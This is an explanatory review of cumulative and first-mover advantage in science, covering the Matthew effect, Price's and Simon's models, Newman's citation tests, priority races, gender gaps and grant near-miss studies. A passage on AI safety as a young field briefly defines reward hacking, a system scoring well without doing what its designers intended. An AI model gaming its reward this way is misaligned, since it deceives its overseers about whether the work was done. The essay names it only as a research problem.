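# Cumulative advantage for early entrants to small, fast-growing research fields

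## What cumulative advantage is and why early entry might bring it

Cumulative advantage is a process in which an early gain raises the chance or size of later gains, so that small initial differences widen. Sociologists took up the idea in the 1960s to explain why a few scientists hold so much of the recognition and resources in their disciplines. It may also explain why the people who lead a research field often joined it while it was small, though they might have done well in any field they picked. Which explanation is right matters to anyone thinking of joining a young field.

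Scientific output and recognition are very unequal. *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (Merton, 1988) cites figures showing that, in a variety of disciplines, 5 or 6 percent of the scientists who publish at all produce about half of the papers. Citations are even more unequal. Of some nineteen million articles in the physical and biological sciences from 1961 to 1980, 0.3 percent were cited more than a hundred times, while 58 percent of those cited at all were cited exactly once. The inequality also persists over time. *Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026) followed 144,314 Polish scientists over thirty years and found that the most productive tenth dominated access to the top journals in every discipline and every period.

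Cumulative advantage would produce a pattern like this, but so would lasting differences in ability. This second explanation, known as the "sacred spark", is that some people are exceptional researchers from the start. Kwiek and Roszka point out that cumulative advantage has particular trouble explaining gaps in output among the youngest scientists, who have had little time to accumulate anything.

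### The Matthew effect

Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) rests largely on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly complained that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown scientists too little for equally good work. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have.

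Showing that credit is unequal requires comparing people who did equal work. Merton saw two situations that come close to this: joint papers, and discoveries that several people make independently. One laureate described a man who had the idea for an experiment but could find nobody willing to carry it out. Others later did it and won the Nobel Prize, while the man who had the idea early gained nothing from it and was, the laureate said, "a footnote".

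The best-documented case of a joint paper dates from 1966, when the population geneticist R. C. Lewontin and the biochemist J. L. Hubby published two papers back to back in one journal issue. They had planned, carried out and written both together, and they alternated the order of their names. Hubby's name came first on the paper that described a method, and Lewontin's came first on the paper that applied it to natural populations. By 1985 the method paper had about 310 citations and the other about 525. Both men attributed the gap to Lewontin being much better known among population geneticists, who were the papers' audience. That is plausible, but population geneticists may simply have had more use for results about natural populations than for a laboratory method.

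Merton also cited a study of American physicists by Stephen Cole, who compared papers of roughly equal quality and found that those by better-known authors drew citations somewhat faster in their first year. Cole judged quality by the citations a paper eventually collected, which the author's fame may also have increased. Most of the early evidence has a similar weakness. Merton thought the laureates' testimony unusually credible because they were describing an unfairness that benefited them. The credit he received for his own 1968 paper is another small piece of evidence, since he later wrote that he had drawn on Zuckerman's material so heavily that the paper should have carried both their names.

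The Matthew effect concerns credit for particular pieces of work, and cumulative advantage is the wider process that such credit can set off. Recognition brings a scientist better facilities, which make more work possible, and that work brings more recognition. Merton saw the same process in institutions. Six American universities trained 22 percent of the country's doctorates in the physical and biological sciences and 69 percent of the doctorates who went on to win a Nobel Prize, though some of that difference must reflect which students went there. In his 1988 definition, the gaps widen only "until dampened by countervailing processes", and he offered a few guesses about what those might be. Talented juniors may leave a department where famous seniors overshadow them, and a poorer university may put its limited money into a few fields where it can compete. A new field is an obvious candidate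 for such investment.

*Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis* treats cumulative advantage as a process within one person's life and the Matthew effect as a process between people, but other writers use the terms interchangeably. Merton's original, narrower sense of "Matthew effect" is worth keeping for discussing early entry, because a person can gain from being early without anyone giving them undue credit.

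### Price's urns

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price expressed cumulative advantage mathematically in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). He started from the observation that success seems to breed success, in that a paper with many citations is more likely to gain another than a paper with few.

Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Drawing red counts as a success, and the ball goes back with an extra red one. Drawing black counts as a failure and ends the game. The chance of success is therefore 1/2 on the first draw, 2/3 after one success, and (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes. In a thousand such games, about 500 will end on the first draw and about 10 will reach at least 99 successes. All the urns were identical at the start, so luck and reinforcement can produce enormous inequality without any differences in quality.

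In the Gospel verse that Merton quoted, the poor lose what they have, but Price's scheme has no penalty for failure. A paper that nobody cites this year is no less likely to be cited in the future than it was before, because not being cited is not really an event. Applied to careers, this means latecomers to a field could fall further behind the early entrants without becoming worse off than they were.

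Neither Merton nor Price explains where the first gain comes from. For Merton, the process begins when someone's work meets or exceeds the standards of an institution or discipline, "whether this be a matter of ability or of chance". Price noticed that reinforcement was too slow to explain a paper's first citations. By his estimate, each citation leads to a new one only about every fourteen years, so a paper needs about fourteen citations to gain one a year. He concluded that peers assess a paper soon after it appears and give it an initial pulse of citations, which he took as a rough measure of its quality.

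Being early may also produce that first pulse. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, pointed out that authors feel obliged to cite something, and that the first papers in a field collect citations more or less regardless of content because they are "the only game in town". Preferential attachment, the rule that a paper's chance of a new citation rises with the citations it already has, then enlarges the head start. First-mover advantage is the extra reward for being early, beyond any reward for the quality of the work.

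### What there is to gain, and how to measure it

An early entrant is someone who began working in a field before its period of fast growth. Such a person may gain citations, posts, and control over money, hiring and training, which is the power to decide who else gets to work in the field and on what. Posts may come more easily because when a university or company wants to hire in a subject that hardly anyone has studied, it has few candidates to choose from. Training matters because it can pass on taste, a sense of which problems are important. Nobel laureates told Zuckerman that this was mostly what they had learned from eminent teachers, and 34 of the 55 American laureates in Merton's count had worked as young men under earlier prizewinners. A person who trains the first generation in a field can shape what later generations think the field is about.

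These gains often go together, but a researcher can have one without the others. A researcher with a widely cited paper may hold no post in the field and control no budget. Conversely, Merton noted that scientists whose research output declines tend to move into other roles, including administration, where they may have more say over money than they had at the height of their research. *Success in Science* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026) offers some indirect support. It reports a survey of more than 10,000 Polish scientists about ten aspects of academic success. The answers fell into four related but distinct groups, with international publication visibility in one and formal career advancement in another. However, the survey recorded what scientists regard as success and does not show who attains it.

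An advantage can also be measured as a difference or as a ratio, and the two can disagree about whether inequality has grown. *What Is the Matthew Effect?* gives the example of two people who deposit $1,000 and $100 in a bank that pays 10 percent interest a year. After ten years the accounts hold $2,594 and $259. The difference has grown from $900 to $2,335, but the richer depositor still has ten times as much as the poorer one.

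Research fields are more complicated than bank accounts because new people keep joining them. Suppose ten people start a field, and it has 100 members after ten years and 1,000 after twenty.

| | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the field | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average citations, the ten early entrants | 200 | 600 |
| Average citations, everyone else | 20 | 30 |
| Early entrants' average lead | 180 | 570 |
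| Early entrants' share of all citations | 53% | 17% |

The early entrants' absolute lead has tripled, but their share of the total has fallen by about two thirds. It is therefore correct to say both that the founders are pulling away and that newcomers are overwhelming them.

A newcomer wants to know how the odds of leading compare for early and later entrants at the same career stage, and neither figure quite measures that. The stage matters because by year 20 the founders have had twenty years to build a reputation, and most of their colleagues have had far fewer. Suppose five of the ten founders were running a research group ten years after they joined. If half of the people who joined in year 10 are running one by year 20, perhaps because several new institutes have opened, then the founders had no advantage on this measure, even though their lead in citations has tripled. If only one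 in twenty of the later group is running one, the founders' chance was ten times as good, even though their share of the citations has fallen sharply.

Such comparisons require cohorts. A cohort is usually a group of people born at about the same time, but Susan B. Carter explains in *Cohorts* that another shared event can define one, such as marriage, migration or finishing school. An entry cohort is everyone who entered a field, or began a career, in the same year or short period.

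Even a fair comparison of cohorts can mislead, because different kinds of people may join at different times. A field with no money or prestige perhaps attracts people who are unusually able, stubborn, or rich enough to do without funding. Some bring prior standing, a reputation earned in another field. If such people do well afterwards, the cause may be who they were rather than when they joined, which would make the difference in outcomes a selection effect. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025), in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, proved that for every model in which fixed personal differences drive success, there is another that generates the same data, in which people start out identical and early luck reinforces itself. Career records alone are therefore not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

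Survivorship bias is the error of judging early entry only by the people who stayed and succeeded, while leaving out those who quit and the fields that died out. Merton made a similar point about late bloomers, since we know only about the ones who eventually bloomed.

### Small, fast-growing fields

Price revived Robert Boyle's phrase "invisible college" to describe an informal group of scientists who work on similar problems and are few enough to deal with one another personally. A field of that size can reasonably be called small. A newcomer to it can meet most of the people who matter, and they will notice the newcomer. Price put the doubling time of the whole scientific literature at about ten years, so a fast-growing field should at least double in clearly less time than that. Fast growth can be confirmed only afterwards, so the people who joined in the first year did not know they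 were early entrants.

It is hard to define a field's borders and to date its start. "When did research on apple trees begin?" Newman asks, and there is no good answer. Social scientists had already been studying networks for decades when physicists began to write about the theory of networks in large numbers in the late 1990s. Newman could treat the physicists' work as a field of its own only because the two groups hardly ever cited each other.

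In other cases, a field that looks new turns out to belong to an older one. A good deal of research followed the discovery that adult animals have neural stem cells, but Newman found no sign that the first papers had a large advantage. Older papers had more citations, but only about as many more as their age would explain. He thought the discovery had opened a branch of an established subject, where the first papers had to compete with plenty of existing literature. The advantage of being early may therefore depend on whether a subject is really separate from neighbouring ones, which can be difficult for people working in it to judge.

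AI safety is a recent field with similarly uncertain borders. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines it broadly, as the field that seeks to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. It also considers the objection that people in the field do not follow this definition in practice, and often treat research that would fit it as marginal. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead defines AI safety as a property of a system, its ability to avoid causing unintended harm. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field's origins to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, as a possible threat to human survival. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned these worries into a technical agenda. Its problems included reward hacking,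 in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and how people can supervise systems whose work is hard to check. Effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good, has strongly influenced the field. The choice of definition changes who counts as an early entrant. Under the broad one, anyone who was trying to prevent harm from AI systems before Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about them could claim to have entered the field first.

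## Why the first papers in a field keep drawing citations

Preferential attachment is precise enough to predict how many more citations a field's first papers should get than its later ones. Newman derived this prediction from Price's 1976 model and compared it with real citations in three research areas.

### The model

Papers appear one at a time, and each cites an average of m earlier ones. A paper's chance of receiving any given citation is proportional to k + r, where k is the number of citations it already has and r is a positive constant. The constant treats every paper as if it started with r extra citations. Without it, a new paper could never get its first citation. Price used r = 1, while Newman let r take any positive value.

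Preferential attachment can occur even when authors don't know how many citations a paper has. They often find papers through other papers' reference lists, and a paper that appears in twenty lists is easier to come across than one that appears in two. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models, describes a model in which an author picks a paper at random and then cites either that paper or one from its reference list. This is enough to produce preferential attachment. In *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review*, Redner found that 110 years of citations in the Physical Review journals were consistent with preferential attachment.

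Newman's prediction follows in a few steps. When a field has n papers, they hold about mn citations between them and rn free ones, so k + r adds up to n(m + r) over the whole field. The next paper gives out m citations, and a paper that already has k can expect to receive m(k + r)/(n(m + r)) of them. This means that whenever the field grows by 1 percent, each paper's k + r grows by about m/(m + r) percent. The i-th paper starts with k + r equal to r. By the time the field has n papers, it has reached r(n/i)^(m/(m + r)). Taking away the free citations leaves the number of real ones the paper can expect:

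r(t^(−1/(α−1)) − 1), where t = i/n and α = 2 + r/m

Here t is a paper's place in the order of publication, regardless of calendar dates, from just above 0 for the first paper to 1 for the latest. A paper's t shrinks as later papers appear, so its expected citation count keeps rising.

The exponent α also describes how unequal citations are, because the share of papers with k citations falls off roughly as k^(−α). Newman could therefore estimate r and α from the distribution of citations, without using publication dates, and then check whether they predicted the effect of publication order. For papers on the theory of networks, he found r = 6.38 and α = 2.28. With those values, the expected number of citations is about 227 for a paper at t = 0.01, 32 at t = 0.1, and 4.6 at t = 0.5. Every paper in the model is equally good, so the fiftyfold gap between 227 and 4.6 comes entirely from publication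 order.

### Newman's test

Testing the prediction requires a field with a clear beginning. Newman chose physicists' work on network theory, his own subject. He took five early, well-cited papers and every paper in physics and related areas that cited them, leaving out review articles. That gave him 2,407 papers from June 1998 to June 2008. The predictions in the last column are averages of the formula over the papers in each tenth.

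| Papers in order of publication | Average citations | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 101 | about 125 |
| Second tenth | 26 | about 22 |
| Last tenth | 0.08 | about 0.3 |

The papers in the last tenth were too new to have been cited much, so the first two tenths make a fairer comparison. The papers in the second tenth appeared only a little later than those in the first, but they drew about a quarter as many citations.

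Newman's way of collecting papers favours the five founding ones, since every other paper had to cite at least one of them to be included. But the advantage extended beyond the most famous papers. The two most cited, one by Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz and the other by Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, had about 2,600 citations each, together roughly a fifth of the first tenth's total. Without them, the average would still be about 80. However, more of the early papers had only a handful of citations than the model predicted, so being early did not guarantee a high count.

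Newman found an advantage of about the predicted size in a second area, the physics of strange matter, which is hypothetical matter containing strange quarks. The papers there spanned 24 years, so the effect can evidently last. Papers from around 1999 to 2001 were cited more than their publication order would predict, which Newman attributed to real scientific developments. The formula fitted badly for adult neural stem cells, the topic that turned out to belong to an older field. Newman suggested using the same test to check claims that a discovery has created a new field.

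Three cases cannot show how common the effect is, especially when one was chosen because it was unusually clean. Newman still drew the cynical moral that a scientist who wants fame should prefer "a modest paper in next year's hottest field" to an outstanding one in this year's.

### Late papers that beat the prediction

In the model, late papers have almost no chance of becoming highly cited, because the earliest ones receive most of the citations. Newman found noticeably more successful late papers than the model predicts. To pick them out, he compared each paper with others published around the same time and measured how many standard deviations its citation count was above their average. The paper by Watts and Strogatz, with 2,623 citations, scored 7.1. A 2006 paper on the evolution of cooperation scored 7.2 with only 63 citations, and he tentatively predicted that it would become influential.

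In *Prediction of highly cited papers*, Newman (2013) checked five years later how the fifty highest-scoring papers had done, excluding any with fewer than five citations in 2008. They had gained a median of 238 citations, compared with 10 for all the papers in the original set. The cooperation paper had gone from 63 citations to 437.

He also drew random control groups of fifty papers with the same total number of citations in 2008, and these papers gained a median of only about 16 citations. This comparison is weaker than it looks because he matched only the totals. A control group could reach the total with two or three famous papers and dozens of obscure ones, in which case the median paper would be obscure.

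The growth rates are more convincing. Between 2008 and 2013, the typical paper's citation count doubled. For the fifty most-cited papers of 2008, the median increase was 2.48-fold, close to the 2.3-fold increase that the formula gives for a field that had grown to 6,976 papers. Citations to Newman's fifty high scorers rose 5.24-fold. He hoped that quality was the reason but said he could not prove it. Even so, the high scorers fell further behind, gaining a median of 238 new citations while the most-cited papers of 2008 gained 376.

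### The very first paper

The first tenth of Newman's network papers contains about 240 papers. Work on an older model implies that the very first paper in a field may do far better than the rest of the first tenth. The economist Herbert Simon proposed the model in 1955, and Price built on it. In the model, items arrive one at a time. Each new item starts its own group with a small probability ρ. Otherwise it copies a random existing item and joins that item's group, so large groups attract more members.

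Dodds, Dewhurst and colleagues (2017), in *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage*, showed that the first group ends up 1/ρ times as large as the pattern among the other groups would suggest. Suppose ρ, the chance that a new arrival starts a new group, is 0.01. The first group is the only one for about 100 steps, so it has about 100 members when the second group starts with one. Both then grow in proportion to their size, so the first stays about 100 times as large as the second on average. The second, however, is only about twice as large as the third. Simon missed this because he studied the overall distribution of group sizes, where one exceptional group among very many makes no visible difference.

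Dodds and colleagues looked for the effect in real citations, using the 1999 paper in which Barabási and Albert introduced the term "scale-free networks" and 692 papers with the phrase in their titles. The 1999 paper had 9.78 times as many citations as the pattern among the others implied. The same pattern gave an estimate of 0.11 for ρ, which predicts a factor of about 9. The match is close, but the margin of error on ρ ran from 0.02 to 0.20, so any factor between 5 and 50 would have fit. The case also suited the model unusually well, since the field had a single founding paper and a phrase that caught on.

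In the model, groups that are early but not first gain much less. From about the tenth group onwards, the likely final ranks in the simulations spanned a hundredfold range, and luck could easily outweigh the difference between arriving tenth and arriving thirtieth. About half of all groups never gained a second member. If several groups already exist when the process starts, they share the first-mover advantage. This may be the more realistic case, since few research fields begin with a single paper.

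### Ageing and quality

The models of Price and Simon do not account for papers going out of date or differing in quality. Each of these facts weakens the prediction that a field's first papers will keep drawing citations.

Differences in quality show up among papers of the same age. Goldberg, Anthony and Evans (2014), in *Modelling Citation Networks*, simulated a version of Price's model and compared it with about 27,000 papers in theoretical high-energy physics from 1992 to 2002. In the simulation, the oldest papers collected many citations and the youngest few, with little variation within a year. Real papers from the same year varied far more. On a logarithmic scale, the variance was 1.78 in the data and 0.33 in the model. A paper one standard deviation above the median for its year on that scale therefore had about 3.8 times the median number of citations in the data and 1.8 times in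 the model. Age explains much less of a paper's success in this field than the model implies.

Goldberg and colleagues reproduced the real citation pattern by changing how authors in their model find papers. In the improved model, about 80 percent of citations come from local searches, which start from papers the author already knows. The other 20 percent go to recently published work, which gives new papers a chance to be cited.

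Ageing works against the early papers. In *Temporal effects in the growth of networks*, Medo, Cimini and Gualdi (2011) compared the citations that each of 450,084 physics papers published since 1893 received in a 91-day period with the number that preferential attachment predicted. They called the ratio the paper's relevance. Among the papers with the highest final citation counts, relevance fell by a factor of 100 in less than three years, but hardly fell any further after ten years or more. *Characterizing and modeling citation dynamics* (2011) proposes a model in which each paper has its own attractiveness, which fades with time, and notes that bursts of citations usually come early in a paper's life.

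Medo and colleagues then built a model in which a paper's chance of a new citation depends on its existing citations multiplied by its current relevance. If relevance fades quickly enough, a paper's expected final citation count depends only on its total relevance over its lifetime, not on its place in the order of publication, so there is no first-mover advantage. Yet this model can produce the same long tail of highly cited papers as ordinary preferential attachment. Very unequal citations in a field are therefore no evidence that its early papers had an advantage.

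These findings contradict Newman's less than they seem to. He claimed an advantage only for the first papers in a self-contained field. Theoretical high-energy physics was already an established subject in 1992, so the oldest papers in Goldberg and colleagues' data were not the first in their field. Nor were most papers in a century of physics. Newman's claim that the advantage lasts for ever does look doubtful, because Redner found that the number of references in a typical physics paper falls exponentially with the age of the cited work. After fifteen years, though, citations to the founding network papers showed little sign of declining. The paper by Watts and Strogatz had gone from 2,623 citations in 2008 to 7,807 in 2013.

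### What the second team loses

A field's first papers may also draw citations because they contain its most important discoveries. Isolating the value of being first requires comparing teams that made the same discovery at about the same time. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 such cases in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

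Researchers could identify races to publish the same structure because journals require structural biologists to deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive keeps each deposit secret until publication, usually for two to six months. If a team deposited its structure before a rival's version became public, it had finished the work independently and would probably have been first had the rival not existed. In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited a structure a week before a team at Leiden University, and the Irvine version became public two months earlier. After five years, the Irvine paper, published in *Science*, had 52 citations, while the Leiden paper, published in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*, had 39.

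On average, the losing project received 21 percent fewer citations over five years and was about 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. The loser still received 44 percent of the pair's citations, a much more even split than the winner-take-all outcome economists often assume. Winners came somewhat more often from top universities, but adjusting for this and other differences between the teams barely changed the result.

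Most of the citation penalty for coming second was due to journal placement. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the second received 16 percent fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4 percent when Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal. This suggests that editors and reviewers, who want new results, reward priority more than readers do.

A laboratory's reputation could matter more than being first. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65 percent of the pair's citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent. An early entrant without a reputation may therefore gain less from being early than an established scientist would.

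The 21 percent penalty is small next to the fourfold gap between the first and second tenths of the network papers. Structural biology already had a large literature, so researchers always had other papers to cite, and five years gives an early lead less time to grow. Hill and Stein measured the reward for being first to a result, and the reward for being first in a field may be much larger. A team that learns early enough that it has lost can also change its plans. Teams that had begun experiments but not yet deposited a structure took 1.4 years longer to deposit one than teams that lost at the last stage. They tended to add further structures and more analysis of what the protein does, which recovered some of the lost credit.

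The structural biologists surveyed expected the loser to receive 59 percent fewer citations, nearly three times the actual penalty. Researchers in other fields may also overestimate the importance of being first, though nobody in the survey was asked about those fields.

### Men's head start in physics

If early papers gain an advantage, people who were kept out of a subject at first should have fewer citations later, even for equally good work. Kong, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi tested this in *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021), using 541,448 papers published between 1893 and 2010. They looked for pairs of similar papers, one with a man as first author and one with a woman. Two papers counted as similar if their reference lists overlapped more than chance would explain.

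Among these pairs, the men's papers had significantly more citations in five of ten subfields. When Kong and colleagues kept only pairs published within three years of each other, the gap was no longer significant in any subfield. Whoever published first tended to have more citations, and a given head start benefited women and men about equally. The team concluded that men's earlier arrival was the main cause of the gap.

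The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. An older paper has had more years to collect citations, so it would usually be ahead even without a first-mover advantage. The three-year limit removes both effects, so it cannot separate them. It also leaves fewer pairs, which makes a real gap harder to detect. Men's papers were still slightly ahead on average in nine of the ten subfields. Among pairs from before 1995, men had a clear lead even with the limit, which timing does not explain. The published version of the study has a more cautious title, *Influence of the first-mover advantage on the gender disparities in physics citations* (2022), and describes the advantage as playing "a crucial role".

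Other researchers have found that biased citing matters too. According to Physics Today's *physics papers authored by women are cited less than those by men*, a study of more than a million papers found this citation gap in all eight subfields it covered. Karimi, who worked on the matched-pairs study, later worked on a model with Jun Sun. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, says the model combines preferential attachment with unequal mixing between men and women.

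In *Emergence of Structural Disparities in the Web of Scientific Citations*, Nettasinghe, Alipourfard and colleagues (2026) compared six large fields and found that women received less recognition than men relative to how much they gave. Authors at the hundred top-ranked institutions were also a minority but received more than their share, so being in a minority cannot fully explain women's lower recognition. In the paper's model, people prefer to cite authors like themselves, and cumulative advantage amplifies that preference. Adding newcomers from the disadvantaged group often does little to close the gap. Timing probably explains part of why women are cited less in physics, but these studies do not show how much.

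### Papers and people

A paper can benefit from being early even if its author never has much of a career in the field, but early entrants also write many of the later papers. One of the highest-scoring papers in Newman's 2013 list was a 2011 paper on controlling networks, co-written by Barabási, who had helped found the field in 1999. Newman had been publishing on networks since at least 2001, and several of his own papers also scored highly, though he left most of them off the list out of modesty. Established researchers, not newcomers, wrote these papers that drew more citations than expected for their publication dates.

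Hill and Stein also found that scientists who lost a race received 20 percent fewer citations for the work they published over the next five years. But winners and losers were already working in the same established field, so the comparison cannot show whether joining a field early helps a career.

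## How early recognition turns into money, collaborators and rank

One success can lead to the next in several ways. People who assess grant applications often take earlier awards into account. A grant pays for staff and equipment, and gives the scientist time to write the next application. Well-known scientists attract collaborators more easily, and other scientists may pay more attention to their work. In any of these ways, an early entrant's first well-cited paper could lead to a senior post. But scientists who kept succeeding through ability alone would have much the same record, so the evidence has to come from comparing people who were equally promising before one of them had a success.

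### The near-miss comparison

The French Academy has only forty seats, so some people who deserve one never get it. Merton described them as occupying "the 41st chair". Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) note in *Matthew* that his remark suggests an experiment comparing people who won a distinction with those who were seriously considered but missed out.

A near-miss comparison estimates the effect of winning a grant by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cut-off. Suppose a committee ranks 100 applicants and can fund 15. The 1st and 100th probably differ in ability, but the 15th and 16th probably don't, because assessors' scores are too rough to separate them. Only the 15th gets the money, so if the 15th does better than the 16th on average over many such competitions, winning is the likely reason. Researchers can check this by testing whether the two groups had similar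 records beforehand and whether other neighbours in the ranking, such as the 13th and 14th, show no such difference afterwards.

The method measures the effect only for people near the cut-off, who may gain more or less from a grant than the obvious winners do. A grant also brings money and prestige together, so the comparison alone cannot show which mattered.

### What a first grant leads to

In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared the two lowest-ranked winners of early-career grants with the two highest-ranked losers in the main Dutch funding scheme for young scientists. The scheme offers recent PhDs an early-career grant of €250,000, and later a mid-career grant of up to €800,000. Committees rank the applicants and fund them strictly in order.

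| | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor in 2018, 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

Applicants at other adjacent ranks did not differ significantly in their chance of winning a mid-career grant. The funding gap between narrow winners and narrow losers also widened with time. Not counting the first grant, the winners had received an average of €40,000 more than the losers four years after the first competition. After eight years the difference was about €180,000, and the winners had received more than twice as much as the losers.

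Bol and colleagues found no sign that the first grant helped winners get later funding by paying for better research. Winning made no visible difference to how much people published or how often others cited them. Later assessors may have been impressed by the earlier grant itself, or the grant may have given winners the time and resources to write a stronger application.

Part of the gap between winners and losers arose because the losers were less likely to apply again. They had not left academia or the country more often than the winners. In the University of Amsterdam's *Inequality in science funding* (2018), Bol suggested that they may have expected to lose again.

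The figures in the table allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap arose because narrow losers applied less often for mid-career grants. Among those who applied, about 44 percent of the narrow winners and 25 percent of the narrow losers got one. If the losers had applied as often as the winners but kept their own success rate, about 15 percent of them would have won instead of 10, closing 5 points of the 16-point gap. If they had instead applied at their own rate but succeeded as often as the winners, about 18 percent would have won, leaving 8 points due to applying less. The difference in application rates therefore explains somewhere between a third and a half of the gap. This assumes that applicants in both groups were equally good. If only the most promising losers tried again, they should have succeeded more often than the winners, and the assessors' preference for previous winners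 was stronger than the figures suggest.

### Do early losers become better scientists?

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) reports a result that seems to contradict cumulative advantage. The study compared young scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which averages $1.3 million over five years. The 561 narrow winners and 623 narrow losers had applied between 1990 and 2005, and the two groups did not differ significantly on any of ten measures, including earlier papers and citations.

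Among those who later applied for or received another NIH grant, the losers did better. They published about as many papers as the winners over the next ten years. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of the losers' papers were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent of the winners' papers. The losers received $270,000 less NIH funding per person in those years, but the two groups' funding did not differ significantly in the following five years.

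However, Wang and colleagues estimated that a narrow loss also raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points. If the weaker losers left, the survivors would look better than the winners even if losing had taught them nothing.

Wang and colleagues first tested this explanation by comparing the earlier records of the winners and losers who had stayed, and found no difference. They then removed the winners with the fewest hits and the most other papers until the same share of each group remained. This raised the winners' hit rate as far as possible, but the losers were still ahead. The team concluded that attrition could not explain the whole gap, and that failure may have taught people something or made them work harder. Changes in topic, institution or collaborators did not account for the losers' success.

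The second test works if everyone who stayed after losing would also have stayed after winning, but that may not be true. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a replication study covering six funders in Canada and Europe, uses a simulation to show how the test can fail. Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 narrow losers of equal ability. Twenty winners apply again, more or less at random, but only the ten losers whose papers have done best do so. Removing the weaker half of the returning winners leaves the best ten of a random twenty, who will still usually look worse than the best ten of a hundred losers.

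The replication team ran a better test by counting all applicants near the cut-off, including those who never applied again. Among those who reapplied, losers had published better-cited work in the meantime than winners, as Wang and colleagues would predict. But among all applicants near the cut-off, winners and losers had nearly the same citation rates afterwards. This suggests that the losers' apparent improvement came from who chose to reapply.

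The replication did not include the NIH, so it does not show what happened there. But in Wang and colleagues' own figures, the losers who stayed produced about 19 percent more hits per person, a difference that was not statistically significant, and there were over a tenth fewer of them. These differences roughly cancel out, so the losers as a group may have produced about as many hits as the winners. Attrition may therefore explain most, and possibly all, of the result there too.

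The same replication gives a much smaller estimate of the effect of winning. Across all applicants, 26 percent of those who won early-career funding later won another grant, compared with 15 percent of those who did not. Among applicants near the funding cut-off, the figures were 20 and 18 percent, and there was about a 9 percent chance that winning had not helped. Most of the overall gap therefore seems to reflect differences between the applicants.

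Previous winners were more likely to apply again, as in the Netherlands, but there was no consistent sign that reviewers gave them higher scores. Wang and colleagues point out that the Dutch scheme lists earlier grants among the criteria for later ones, so it may be unusual. An early success may help applicants much more where the rules require assessors to reward it.

### Attention to work already published

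Prestige may also change how scientists treat a person's papers. Azoulay and colleagues tested this using appointments to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which gives leading American life scientists large research budgets while they stay at their own universities. An appointment could improve a scientist's later papers by paying for better research, but it cannot change papers already in print. If those older papers start to attract more citations, the scientist's new status is probably responsible.

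The team compared 424 scientists appointed by HHMI between 1984 and 2003 with winners of early-career prizes in the same subjects. They matched each of 3,636 papers that the HHMI scientists had published before their appointment with a paper by one of the prize winners. The two papers in each pair appeared in the same journal and year, had about the same number of authors, and had been cited at almost the same rate until the appointment.

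The appointment made little difference overall. Papers published two or more years before it gained almost nothing, but those from the year just before it gained about 24 citations over the next ten years, on top of the 68 a comparable paper would collect. That would move a paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st. MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity* reports an overall increase of 12 percent for the published version of the study, and quotes Azoulay as saying the effect is not "overwhelming".

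Even for recent papers, the HHMI appointment may not have caused all of the gain. The twins are least reliable for these papers, which had at most a year or so of citations to match on. HHMI's committee may also have recognised promising new work before it attracted citations. Azoulay and colleagues found that the extra citations did not come from members of the scientific elite, the group from which the committee is drawn, but this does not rule out that the committee was good at picking papers.

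The effect was larger for papers in less prestigious journals, those on newer topics, and those that drew on several fields. It was also larger for scientists who were younger or less eminent when HHMI appointed them. Azoulay and colleagues think that readers rely more on an author's status when a paper's quality is hard to judge. If they are right, recognition could be worth more in a young field, where few people know enough to assess the work directly.

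### Well-known co-authors

A junior researcher can also benefit from someone else's reputation. In *Achieving competitive advantage in academia through early career coauthorship with top scientists*, Li, Aste and colleagues (2019) studied 22,601 researchers in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics with careers of at least twenty years. They defined top scientists as the 5 percent most cited in their discipline in a given year, and tested whether coauthoring a paper with a top scientist in the first three years of a career affected a researcher's later career.

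Having a top scientist as a co-author seemed to help most junior researchers. Among those who were not in the top tenth of their peers for early papers, early citations or the prestige of their institution, 27.2 percent of those with a top co-author were top scientists in the twentieth year of their careers, compared with 15.7 percent of the rest. For people in the top tenth on all three measures, a top co-author made no difference.

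To make a fairer comparison, Li and colleagues formed 4,875 pairs of researchers with similar early records. In each pair, only one had a top co-author. The study included only people with ten or fewer citations in their first three years. Researchers with a top co-author got more citations for the papers they published from their fourth year onwards, ranging from 15 percent more in neuroscience to 38 percent more in physics. They also went on to write more papers with top scientists, which could be how the advantage accumulates.

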